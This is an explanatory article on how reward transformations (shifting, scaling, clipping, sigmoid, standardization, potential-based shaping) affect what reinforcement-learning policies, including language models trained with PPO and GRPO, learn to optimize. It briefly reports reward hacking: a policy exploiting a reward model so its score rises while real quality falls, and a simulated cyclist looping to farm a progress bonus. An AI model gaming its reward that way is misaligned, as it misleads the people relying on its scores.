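# How reward transformations change what a policy learns to optimize

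## What a reward is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores called rewards. The system takes an action, a program or a second model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Much of the early work used games and simulated robots. Developers now also use the method to train language models that only continue text to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

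Engineers often change the raw reward before the training algorithm uses it. They may subtract an average, divide by a measure of spread, clip extreme values or apply a nonlinear function. Any such function is called a reward transformation. Most of the common ones are monotone, which means they never reverse the order of two outputs' rewards. Researchers disagree about how far preserving this order also preserves what the system learns.

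### States, actions and returns

At each step the system is in some state and takes an action. The policy, written π, is the rule that links the two: for every state it gives a probability to each available action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ, which in a neural network are its weights. After each action the environment supplies a reward and the next state, until the episode ends. The full record of an episode is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards,

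R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest average return.

A language model fits this scheme in two ways. The first treats the whole response as a single action. The state is the prompt x, the action is the complete response y, and the episode ends immediately with a reward r(x, y). OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes its set-up this way and calls it a bandit, the standard name for a problem with a single decision. The second treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the reward comes only with the last token.

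The two descriptions agree on more than one might expect. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Discounting rarely makes the token-level and single-action descriptions differ either. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets γ = 1 because every response ends, so the return over the chain of tokens equals the response's score. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the single-action description may fit better, since only the finished text gets a score. The token-level description matters when an algorithm gives different credit to different tokens in the same response, as PPO does.

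### From reward to update

For a single prompt, the average reward is a sum over all possible responses, J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y). Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises it fastest. Only π depends on θ, so

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting that in yields

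∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x),

which is the average of r ∇log π over responses that the policy itself writes. An average can be estimated from samples. The recipe is therefore to sample a response, find the change of parameters that would make it more probable, and move that way by an amount proportional to the reward. If the reward is negative, the step goes the other way. Ronald Williams published this update in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out how close it is to ordinary supervised training, except that the model writes its own examples and each example carries a weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, the wrong answers have weight 0 and drop out.

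Practitioners almost always subtract a baseline b from the reward and weight the step by r − b. This doesn't change the average update. The baseline adds −b times the average of ∇log π, and that average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0, because probabilities sum to one. The argument requires that b not depend on the sampled action, but b may depend on the prompt or any earlier text.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards can make training steps less noisy without changing their average. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of answer A against answer B, and currently gives each a probability of one half. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, then before scaling by the step size, sampling A moves the parameter by 0.5 and sampling B moves it by 0, for an average of 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the steps to +50.5 and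 −50. Their average is still 0.25, but any single step is almost entirely noise. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the original rewards instead makes the step exactly 0.25 for both samples.

The best-known baseline is V(s), the average return from state s under the current policy. If Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s, then the advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

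### PPO

The plain update uses each batch of samples for one step, and taking many steps on the same batch often badly damages the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which allows several passes over a batch while limiting how much the policy can gain by moving away from the one that collected it.

On a language model, a round of PPO starts with sampling. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward source scores each finished response. The algorithm then assigns a reward to every token:

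rₜ = −β log( π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ), plus the score r(x, y) if yₜ is the last token.

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the text so far, and π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. This is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for tokens that the policy makes more probable than the reference model does. The coefficient β scales the penalty, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it at 0.05 in most of its runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this arrangement as the usual one.

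Over a whole response, the token rewards add up to r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the β penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In their writing-style tasks, it also kept the text coherent, which their judges were not grading. Because the score and penalty are combined in one sum, only their relative size affects which policy is favoured, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

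Next comes credit for individual tokens. A second network, the critic, predicts the return still to come from each partial response, and PPO trains it by shrinking the squared error of its predictions. The change in prediction across one token, together with that token's reward, is the residual

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed two years before PPO, adds up the residuals from the current token onward with shrinking weights:

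Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. Take a response of three tokens with a final score of 1, γ = 1 and no KL penalty. Let the critic predict 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second. The residuals are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. At λ = 0 these are the advantages, so the update makes the second token less likely: the prediction fell when it appeared. At λ = 1 each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before the token, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and all three tokens become more likely. The λ = 1 estimate adds no bias however poor the critic is, but it is noisy. Lower values are steadier and inherit the critic's mistakes. (The residual also has the form of potential-based shaping, a way of adding reward that has its own theory, with the critic's prediction as the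 potential.)

Finally, PPO updates the policy. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the new policy and its probability when sampled, and it maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip replaces any value outside the interval by the nearest end. With the common choice ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and a token with negative advantage none once it has fallen by 20 percent. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit. The clipping acts on probabilities. Clipping a reward, which appears below, is a separate operation with the same name.

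### GRPO

The critic in PPO is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token has a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore dropped it. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them r₁ to r_G, and gives every token of response i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

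GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. This mean includes the response's own reward, rᵢ, but that only shortens the step a little, because rᵢ minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the mean of the other rewards. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the argument for a baseline does not cover. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective as a separate term, so only the scores are standardized.

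*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, used groups of 16. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 8 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

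### Where the scores come from

Many training runs use a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades: Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine distinctions as absolute numbers. The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

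The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A lead of 1 point gives a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 4 points gives a 98 percent chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the judges' actual choices.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that adding any function of the prompt to the scores doesn't change the fit. The unit is meaningful because the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Developers transformed these scores from the start. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1,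 so differences in score were no longer log-odds.

When a program can check the answer, it can replace the reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1* the checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives a constant reward for a verified answer and 0 otherwise, and trains with PPO. With a 0/1 reward, the average reward on a prompt is the success rate p, the probability that the policy answers it correctly. *DeepSeek-R1* uses reward models only for general tasks such as writing, because its developers had seen reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy exploited the reward model and the score rose while the quality it should measure fell. The reasoning reward in *DeepSeek-R1* also includes a component for correct formatting, so the total can take more than two values.

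### The transformations, on three answers

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to one prompt as 6, 2 and −1. The table shows how each of the main transformations changes these scores.

| Transformation | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Shift | r − 3 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Scale | r / 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clip | limit r to between −2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
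| Sigmoid | σ(r) | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r) | −0.002 | −0.127 | −1.313 |
| Standardization | (r − mean) / std | 1.28 | −0.12 | −1.16 |
| Forcing positive | r + 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

No row ranks B above A or C above B, but clipping makes A and B equal, and after that no training algorithm can distinguish them. Whether clipping creates a tie depends on its limits. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that clips at one standard deviation above and below the running mean. With the mean and standard deviation of these three scores, it would give 5.2, 2 and −0.53, with no tie.

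The sigmoid does change the spacing between scores. The raw scores of A and B differ by 4 points, and those of B and C by 3. After the sigmoid, the gap between A and B is 0.12 and the gap between B and C is 0.61, about five times as wide. The log-sigmoid also flattens high scores, but for very low ones it changes almost one-for-one with the raw score, so the rewards for terrible answers still differ a great deal. The spacing also depends on where the scores fall on the curve. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response before applying the sigmoid. If that score is 2, the sigmoid returns 0.98, 0.50 and 0.05, and the two gaps are nearly equal.

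Both the shift and the standardization also turn B's positive score negative. Without a further baseline, the plain update then makes B less likely instead of more likely.

Standardization is only guaranteed to preserve the order of scores when it uses the same mean and spread for all of them. GRPO computes both separately for each prompt, so an answer to one prompt can get a higher advantage than an answer to another prompt that has a higher raw score.

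When a reward can only be 0 or 1, squashing it with an order-preserving function that keeps the two values distinct is equivalent to scaling it by a positive number and adding a constant. Any such function maps 0 to some number and 1 to a larger one, and a positive scaling and a shift can produce the same two numbers.

A transformation that leaves the ranking unchanged can still change which policy is best. When each response has a fixed score and nothing else counts, the best policy always gives answer A, and no strictly increasing transformation changes that. But the best policy can change when a response's outcome depends on chance. Suppose one response leads half the time to an outcome worth 6 and half the time to one worth −1, while another always leads to an outcome worth 2. The first response has the higher average, 2.5. After the sigmoid is applied to each outcome's reward, the first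 response averages 0.63 and the second scores higher, at 0.88.

Under a KL penalty, training reaches a policy that weights each response by its reference probability times e^(r/β), so gaps between scores become ratios between probabilities. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the raw scores make A about 55 times as probable as B. With the sigmoid-transformed scores, A is only 1.12 times as probable.

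Finally, a reward transformation can change the path of learning. Adding 100 to both rewards in the two-answer example did not change the best policy or the average update, but it made each step at least about a hundred times larger than the signal it carried. A real run has a limited number of steps, so the policy it ends with depends on the path those steps take.

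## Changes of reward that provably leave the best policy alone

The strictest view of reward transformations is that an engineer should change a reward only where a theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. This view grew out of failures in "reward shaping", the practice of adding rewards to guide learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for progress toward a goal. Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, that the cyclist rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. Researchers wanted to know which added rewards could never cause this kind of failure.

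### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the answer in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is safe, as utility theory had long established. It is also safe to add to each step's reward a bonus of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state that the step leaves, s′ is the state it enters and γ is the discount factor. The function Φ, called the potential, can assign any number to any state. An engineer might make it higher for states nearer the goal, so that a step forward usually earns something and a step back costs something.

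The proof is a short sum. A bonus at step t counts γᵗ times in the return, so over T steps the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same power of γ, so it cancels. In an endless task, the last term goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the comparison with physics behind the name: in a conservative force field, the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

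### A chain of three states

Suppose a task has states A, B and G. The agent starts at A, where its only move is to B. From B it can move to G, which earns 1 and ends the task, or go back to A. All other steps earn 0, and γ = 0.9. The best policy goes straight to G, for a return of 0.9.

Suppose an engineer adds an ordinary bonus of 0.45 for each step from A to B. The agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by returning to A. The best policy is now to loop forever and never reach G, because looping brings 0.45 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37, while going straight to G brings 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35.

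A potential of 0.5 at B and 0 at A and G gives the same bonus for the step from A to B, since 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. But it also subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every step out of B. The discounted total of these changes over one loop is then 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.

| Behaviour | Return with no bonus | With the ordinary bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
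| One loop, then G | 0.73 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| Looping forever | 0 | 2.37 | 0 |

The ordinary bonus reverses the ranking of the three behaviours. The potential-based bonus leaves their returns unchanged because the potential at A is 0. If it were 0.3, all three returns would fall by 0.3.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The result shows only that no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy whatever the transitions are (which states the actions lead to). Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a proof that every useful bonus must be potential-based.

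In the chain, an ordinary bonus of 0.1 for the step from A to B leaves the best policy unchanged, because looping forever earns 0.53 and going straight to G earns 1.0. The bonus changes the best policy only if it exceeds about 0.21. But that threshold depends on the task. If the goal were worth 0.3 instead of 1, the same bonus of 0.1 would make looping better, by 0.53 to 0.37.

The converse can be shown by comparing the total bonus along different routes. Suppose that from each state s, every endless route collects the same total bonus, T(s). Then T(s) = F(s, s′) + γT(s′), and setting Φ = −T puts F in the potential-based form. So if a bonus is not potential-based, two routes from some state must collect different totals. If the agent can choose between those routes, and the true reward is only slightly higher on the one with the smaller bonus, the difference in bonus outweighs the difference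 in reward, and the route with the lower true reward becomes optimal.

The 1999 version of this argument assumes that the engineer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. Engineers usually know more. Someone building a maze-solver may not know where the walls are, but does know that the agent can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe additions in many cases of such partial knowledge. Their result holds if, whenever a state has two possible successors, the agent can choose between them by taking different actions in at least one world consistent with what the engineer knows.

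A bonus that depends on the agent's history, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, can also leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes a scheme by Forbes and colleagues in which the algorithm later subtracts each bonus, multiplied by 1/γ for every step of delay. The best policy stays the same if the algorithm has subtracted every bonus in full by the end of the episode and no correction depends on later events. The bonus in the chain follows this pattern, since the agent gains 0.45 on reaching B and loses 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 one step later.

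### Tasks that end

If a task stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and the agent's choices affect both N and the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this breaks the guarantee. An agent chooses between two final states, worth 0 and 100. The potential is 0 at the start, 1,000 at the worthless state and 10 at the valuable one. With the bonus, the agent gets 1,000γ for reaching the worthless state and 100 + 10γ for reaching the valuable one, so it prefers the worthless state whenever γ exceeds 10/99. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 900 and 109.

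The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where the episode stops. This also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the bonus on the final step, but that only moves the problem back by one state, because the states just before the end can have equally unequal potentials. With a zero potential at the end of the chain, the step into G earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. This reduction offsets the bonus that the agent received for reaching B, so it does not penalize success.

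### A constant added at every step

The rule for endings determines when an engineer can safely add a constant c to the reward of every step. A potential with the same value k in every state gives a bonus of γk − k = −(1 − γ)k. Setting k = −c/(1 − γ) makes this equal to c. In an endless task, then, a constant shift is a potential-based bonus with Φ = −c/(1 − γ). It raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), which is the sum c + γc + γ²c + …

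In a task that ends, the final state must have potential 0 instead of k. The bonus for the final step would then have to be γ × 0 − k = c/(1 − γ), but a plain shift adds only c there. Over N steps, the plain shift adds

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ),

which depends on N. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

With c = 0.2 in the chain, going straight to G returns 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.18 = 1.28, while looping forever returns 0.2/0.1 = 2. Any c above about 0.11 makes looping the best policy. If the final step instead adds c/(1 − γ) = 2, going straight returns 2.9 and keeps its original lead of 0.9 over looping.

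When γ = 1, a constant potential produces no bonus, and adding c to every step's reward adds cN to the return of an N-step episode. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, as in language-model training when a whole response is treated as one action and N is always 1. The result is consistent with being free to subtract a baseline, because a baseline is subtracted from the whole return that follows an action, whereas a shift to each step's reward accumulates with every further step.

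### Potentials as starting values

Wiewiora (2003) offered another way to understand the theorem in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions. Consider one learner that receives a potential-based bonus and another that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After the same experience, and with Q denoting the first learner's table, their errors are

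r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action and can be moved outside the maximum. Both learners therefore make the same correction each time, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on the gaps between action values, such as usually taking the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one, therefore produces identical behaviour in both learners.

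A potential therefore acts like an initial guess of the values that experience corrects, and Q-learning with suitable settings reaches the right values from any initial guess. The equivalence also explains why the potential must be zero at the end, since the algorithm fixes the value of a final state at zero and leaves no guess to correct. Wiewiora extended the result to related algorithms, but the proof is for values stored in tables. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

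### Potentials that change over time or depend on the action

In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that an engineer can revise the potential during training without changing the best policy if the bonus is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). This bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. The next step subtracts the same Φₜ₊₁(s′), so the intermediate potentials still cancel in the discounted sum. The potentials must stay bounded in an endless task, and a task that ends still needs a fixed final potential, normally zero.

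When an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them again later, it matters when the potential is computed. Bahrpeyma points out that the cancellation breaks if one end of a stored step uses the recorded potential and the other uses a freshly computed one. Recomputing both from the current potential gives a valid bonus at that moment, but the learner then faces a new problem each time the potential changes.

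Potentials can also depend on actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), which lets an engineer recommend a particular action. The leftover term, −Φ(s, a), now differs between the actions in a state, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. In the chain, going on from B has a true value of 1 and going back has a true value of 0.81. If the engineer recommends going on by giving it a potential of 0.3 and going back a potential of 0, the learned values become 0.7 and 0.81, and without the correction the learner goes back.

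Finding a suitable potential is hard, and people often find it easier to give advice directly, for instance that moving right or down is good. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential from any such advice. It treats the advice with its sign reversed as a reward, and learns Φ(s, a) as the return from that reward. They believed that if Φ started at zero, the learner would not need to add the potential back to its action values. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this was an error, because the learner must add back the current potential, which does not stay at zero.

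Once Φ has settled, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′), so the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice itself. The learner is then receiving an ordinary bonus again, and advice worth 0.45 for moving from A to B would recreate the endless loop. When Behboudian and colleagues added the right correction, the best policy survived but good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training, gradually reducing that bias to zero.

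### Which changes preserve what

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) considered every possible change to a reward, not only added bonuses, and worked out what each kind preserves in a given environment. When a task ends, they treat it as staying forever in a final state with reward 0 and potential 0.

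| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The return of every trajectory | Potential-based bonuses with Φ = 0 at all starting states |
| All returns, up to one shared constant | Potential-based bonuses with the same Φ at all starting states |
| Preferences between all gambles over trajectories | The same bonuses, plus multiplication by a positive constant |
| The best policy when training also rewards randomness at a fixed weight | Any potential-based bonus, plus redistribution between outcomes |
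| The set of best policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

In every row, rewards for impossible steps can also change freely. Redistribution means changing what an action earns in each of its possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. If a response earns 6 or −1 with equal probability, an engineer can replace both rewards with 2.5. This is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only while the probabilities stay the same. If the better outcome starts occurring nine times in ten, the original reward averages 5.3, but the replacement still averages 2.5.

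The fourth row omits scaling because doubling the rewards with a fixed weight on randomness makes the best policy less random, just as doubling every score weakens a KL penalty.

For the last row, Skalse and colleagues give an exact test. There must be a function Ψ of the state such that, for every action, the average of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality only for the actions that were originally best. Ψ serves as the new value function. The ordinary bonus of 0.1 in the chain passes with Ψ = 1 at A and B and 0 at G. Moving from A to B gives 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, moving from B to G gives 1, and moving from B back to A gives 0.9.

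The table has no row for the ordering of all policies from best to worst, because Skalse and colleagues do not determine exactly which reward changes preserve it. Their results do show that many changes preserve it. Each policy is a gamble over trajectories, so every change in the third row preserves the ordering. All potential-based bonuses and redistributions also preserve it, because they shift every policy's average return by the same amount.

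### Non-linear functions of each step's reward

Applying a square root or a sigmoid to every reward keeps the individual rewards in order, but in general this change belongs to none of these classes. Skalse and colleagues found that, apart from changes to impossible steps, a change preserves the ranking of all partial trajectories only if it is monotone and maps 0 to 0. In many environments, however, functions that meet both conditions still alter that ranking.

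One reason that taking the square root of each reward can change the best policy is that returns are sums. Suppose one path earns 10 and then 0, while another earns 4 and then 4. With γ = 0.9, their returns are 10 and 7.6, so the first path is better. After the square root, their returns are 3.16 and 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so the second is better. A potential-based bonus would have changed both returns by the same amount, and a positive scaling would have kept their ratio, so the first path would have stayed best in either case.

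Chance causes similar reversals even when there is only one reward, as in the earlier choice between a certain 2 and a gamble between 6 and −1. With raw scores, the gamble has the higher expected value once the probability of 6 exceeds 3/7, or 43 percent, but after the sigmoid that probability has to exceed 84 percent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that only positive affine transformations preserve all preferences between gambles.

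The requirement that 0 map to 0 also matters, even when the only rewards are 0 and 1 and squashing just scales and shifts them. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so in the chain the agent would receive 0.5 on every step that doesn't reach the goal. Going straight to G would return 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 1.16, while looping forever would return more, 5. The hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped function, maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 0.76. In this task it only scales the rewards, so the best policy stays the same.

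### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Few training runs reach the best policy, so it matters how a change affects the others. Potential-based bonuses preserve the ranking of all policies, poor ones included. Changes that preserve only the set of best policies can reorder the rest. If an engineer raised the score of the worst of those three answers from −1 to 5.9, the best answer would still be the one worth 6, but a policy that learned to give the second-best answer would now give the one that was originally the worst. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ordering for this reason.

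These theorems don't cover how quickly training improves a policy. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential, which in the chain means 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. Each correct step then earns 0 and going back from B earns −0.19, so the agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead. A badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make learning far slower. Wiewiora notes that when the initial values are too low, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high initial values and a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko improved learning in neural networks by adding a constant to the potential, though in theory this should make no difference.

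In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to the agent's current estimate of the optimal values, multiplied by a constant η, because the optimal values are not known in advance. On 40 Atari games, with 10 million training steps each, shaping raised the median human-normalized score, and η of about 2 worked best. Their proof that learning converges requires η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and never more than 1, so the proof does not cover the best setting at any discount factor γ.

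## The view that any order-preserving change serves the same goal

Squashing each step's reward can change which policy is best, because returns are sums and outcomes depend on chance. Neither complication arises when a language model gets one fixed score for a finished response. The best response to a prompt is then the one with the highest score, and it still has the highest score after any strictly increasing transformation. This fact motivates a more permissive view, in which the ranking of responses is the goal and the numbers only help a training algorithm reach it.

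### Choosing the best of several answers

The view holds exactly for best-of-n sampling, which uses a reward without any training. A model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derived how often this procedure returns each response. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the model writes y in one attempt, and F(y) the probability that it writes something with a lower score. If no two responses tie, their formula simplifies to

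P(y is returned) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))ⁿ − F(y)ⁿ.

When no two answers tie, the probability that best-of-n sampling returns y is the chance that all n responses score no higher than y, minus the chance that all of them score lower. Only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to write answers A, B and C, which score 6, 2 and −1. With n = 4, the procedure returns A 80 percent of the time, B 19 percent and C 1 percent. Applying a sigmoid to the scores leaves these figures the same. Clipping the scores at 2 changes them because A and B then tie. If the procedure breaks ties at random, it returns A and B 49 percent of the time each.

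A trained policy can inherit this invariance. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that a single sample does the work of n. They showed that a lower bound on their objective is

(n − 1) × (average of log F(y)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is ordinary KL-penalized training with log F(y) as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. They tested the method on writing positive film reviews, using two measures of quality. On each measure, it supplied half of the best trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference model. PPO on the raw score supplied 4 percent on one measure and 33 percent on the other.

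So a policy can do well even if its training doesn't use the distances between raw scores. But the spacing of rewards still matters in this method, because the logarithm of F replaces the reward model's spacing with a new one.

### Rewards with only two values

As noted earlier, any increasing function f of a 0/1 reward is only a shift and a scale:

f(r) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0)) r.

Suppose a transformation f is applied to a reward of 0 or 1, and the whole response is treated as one action. The constant f(0) drops out of the average update, just as a baseline does. The factor f(1) − f(0) changes the step size and, if there is a KL penalty, the penalty's strength relative to the reward. GRPO also removes this factor, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 whether the two rewards are 0 and 1, 0.5 and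 0.73, or −10 and 1,000.

A 0/1 reward has only two values, so curving it can't have a non-linear effect on training. GRPO still does more than rescale REINFORCE, because it gives a correct answer a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers in the group are correct. This non-linearity comes from the group's statistics, so it acts on the success rate p.

### From weights to an objective

Davis and Recht worked out what an algorithm with such weights optimizes. The algorithm samples G responses to a prompt, multiplies each response's ∇log π by a weight, and averages the results. A response's weight is b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong, where s is the number of correct responses among the other G − 1.

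Consider a fixed value of s. The algorithm samples the responses independently, so knowing s reveals nothing about the response in question. Since π ∇log π = ∇π, its average contribution is

b_s × (sum of ∇π over correct answers) + a_s × (sum of ∇π over wrong answers).

The probabilities of the correct answers sum to p and those of the wrong answers sum to 1 − p, so the contribution is b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p.

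It remains to average over s. If P(s) is the binomial probability of s successes in G − 1 attempts, the expected update is w(p) ∇p, with

w(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) P(s).

By the chain rule, w(p) ∇p is the gradient of h(p), where h is a function whose derivative is w. So on average, the algorithm performs gradient ascent on the mean of h(p) over the prompts. If correct answers always get larger weights than wrong ones, h is increasing. For a single prompt, all such algorithms move the parameters in the same average direction, ∇p, and differ only in how far they move them.

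### The objectives of three algorithms

Plain REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so w(p) = 1 and h(p) = p, the success rate.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers, averages ∇log π over the correct ones, and skips the prompt if there are none. The average of ∇log π over correct answers is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. A group contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ, so

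w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ) / p.

As G grows, this approaches 1/p, the slope of log p. An algorithm that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers optimizes log p exactly.

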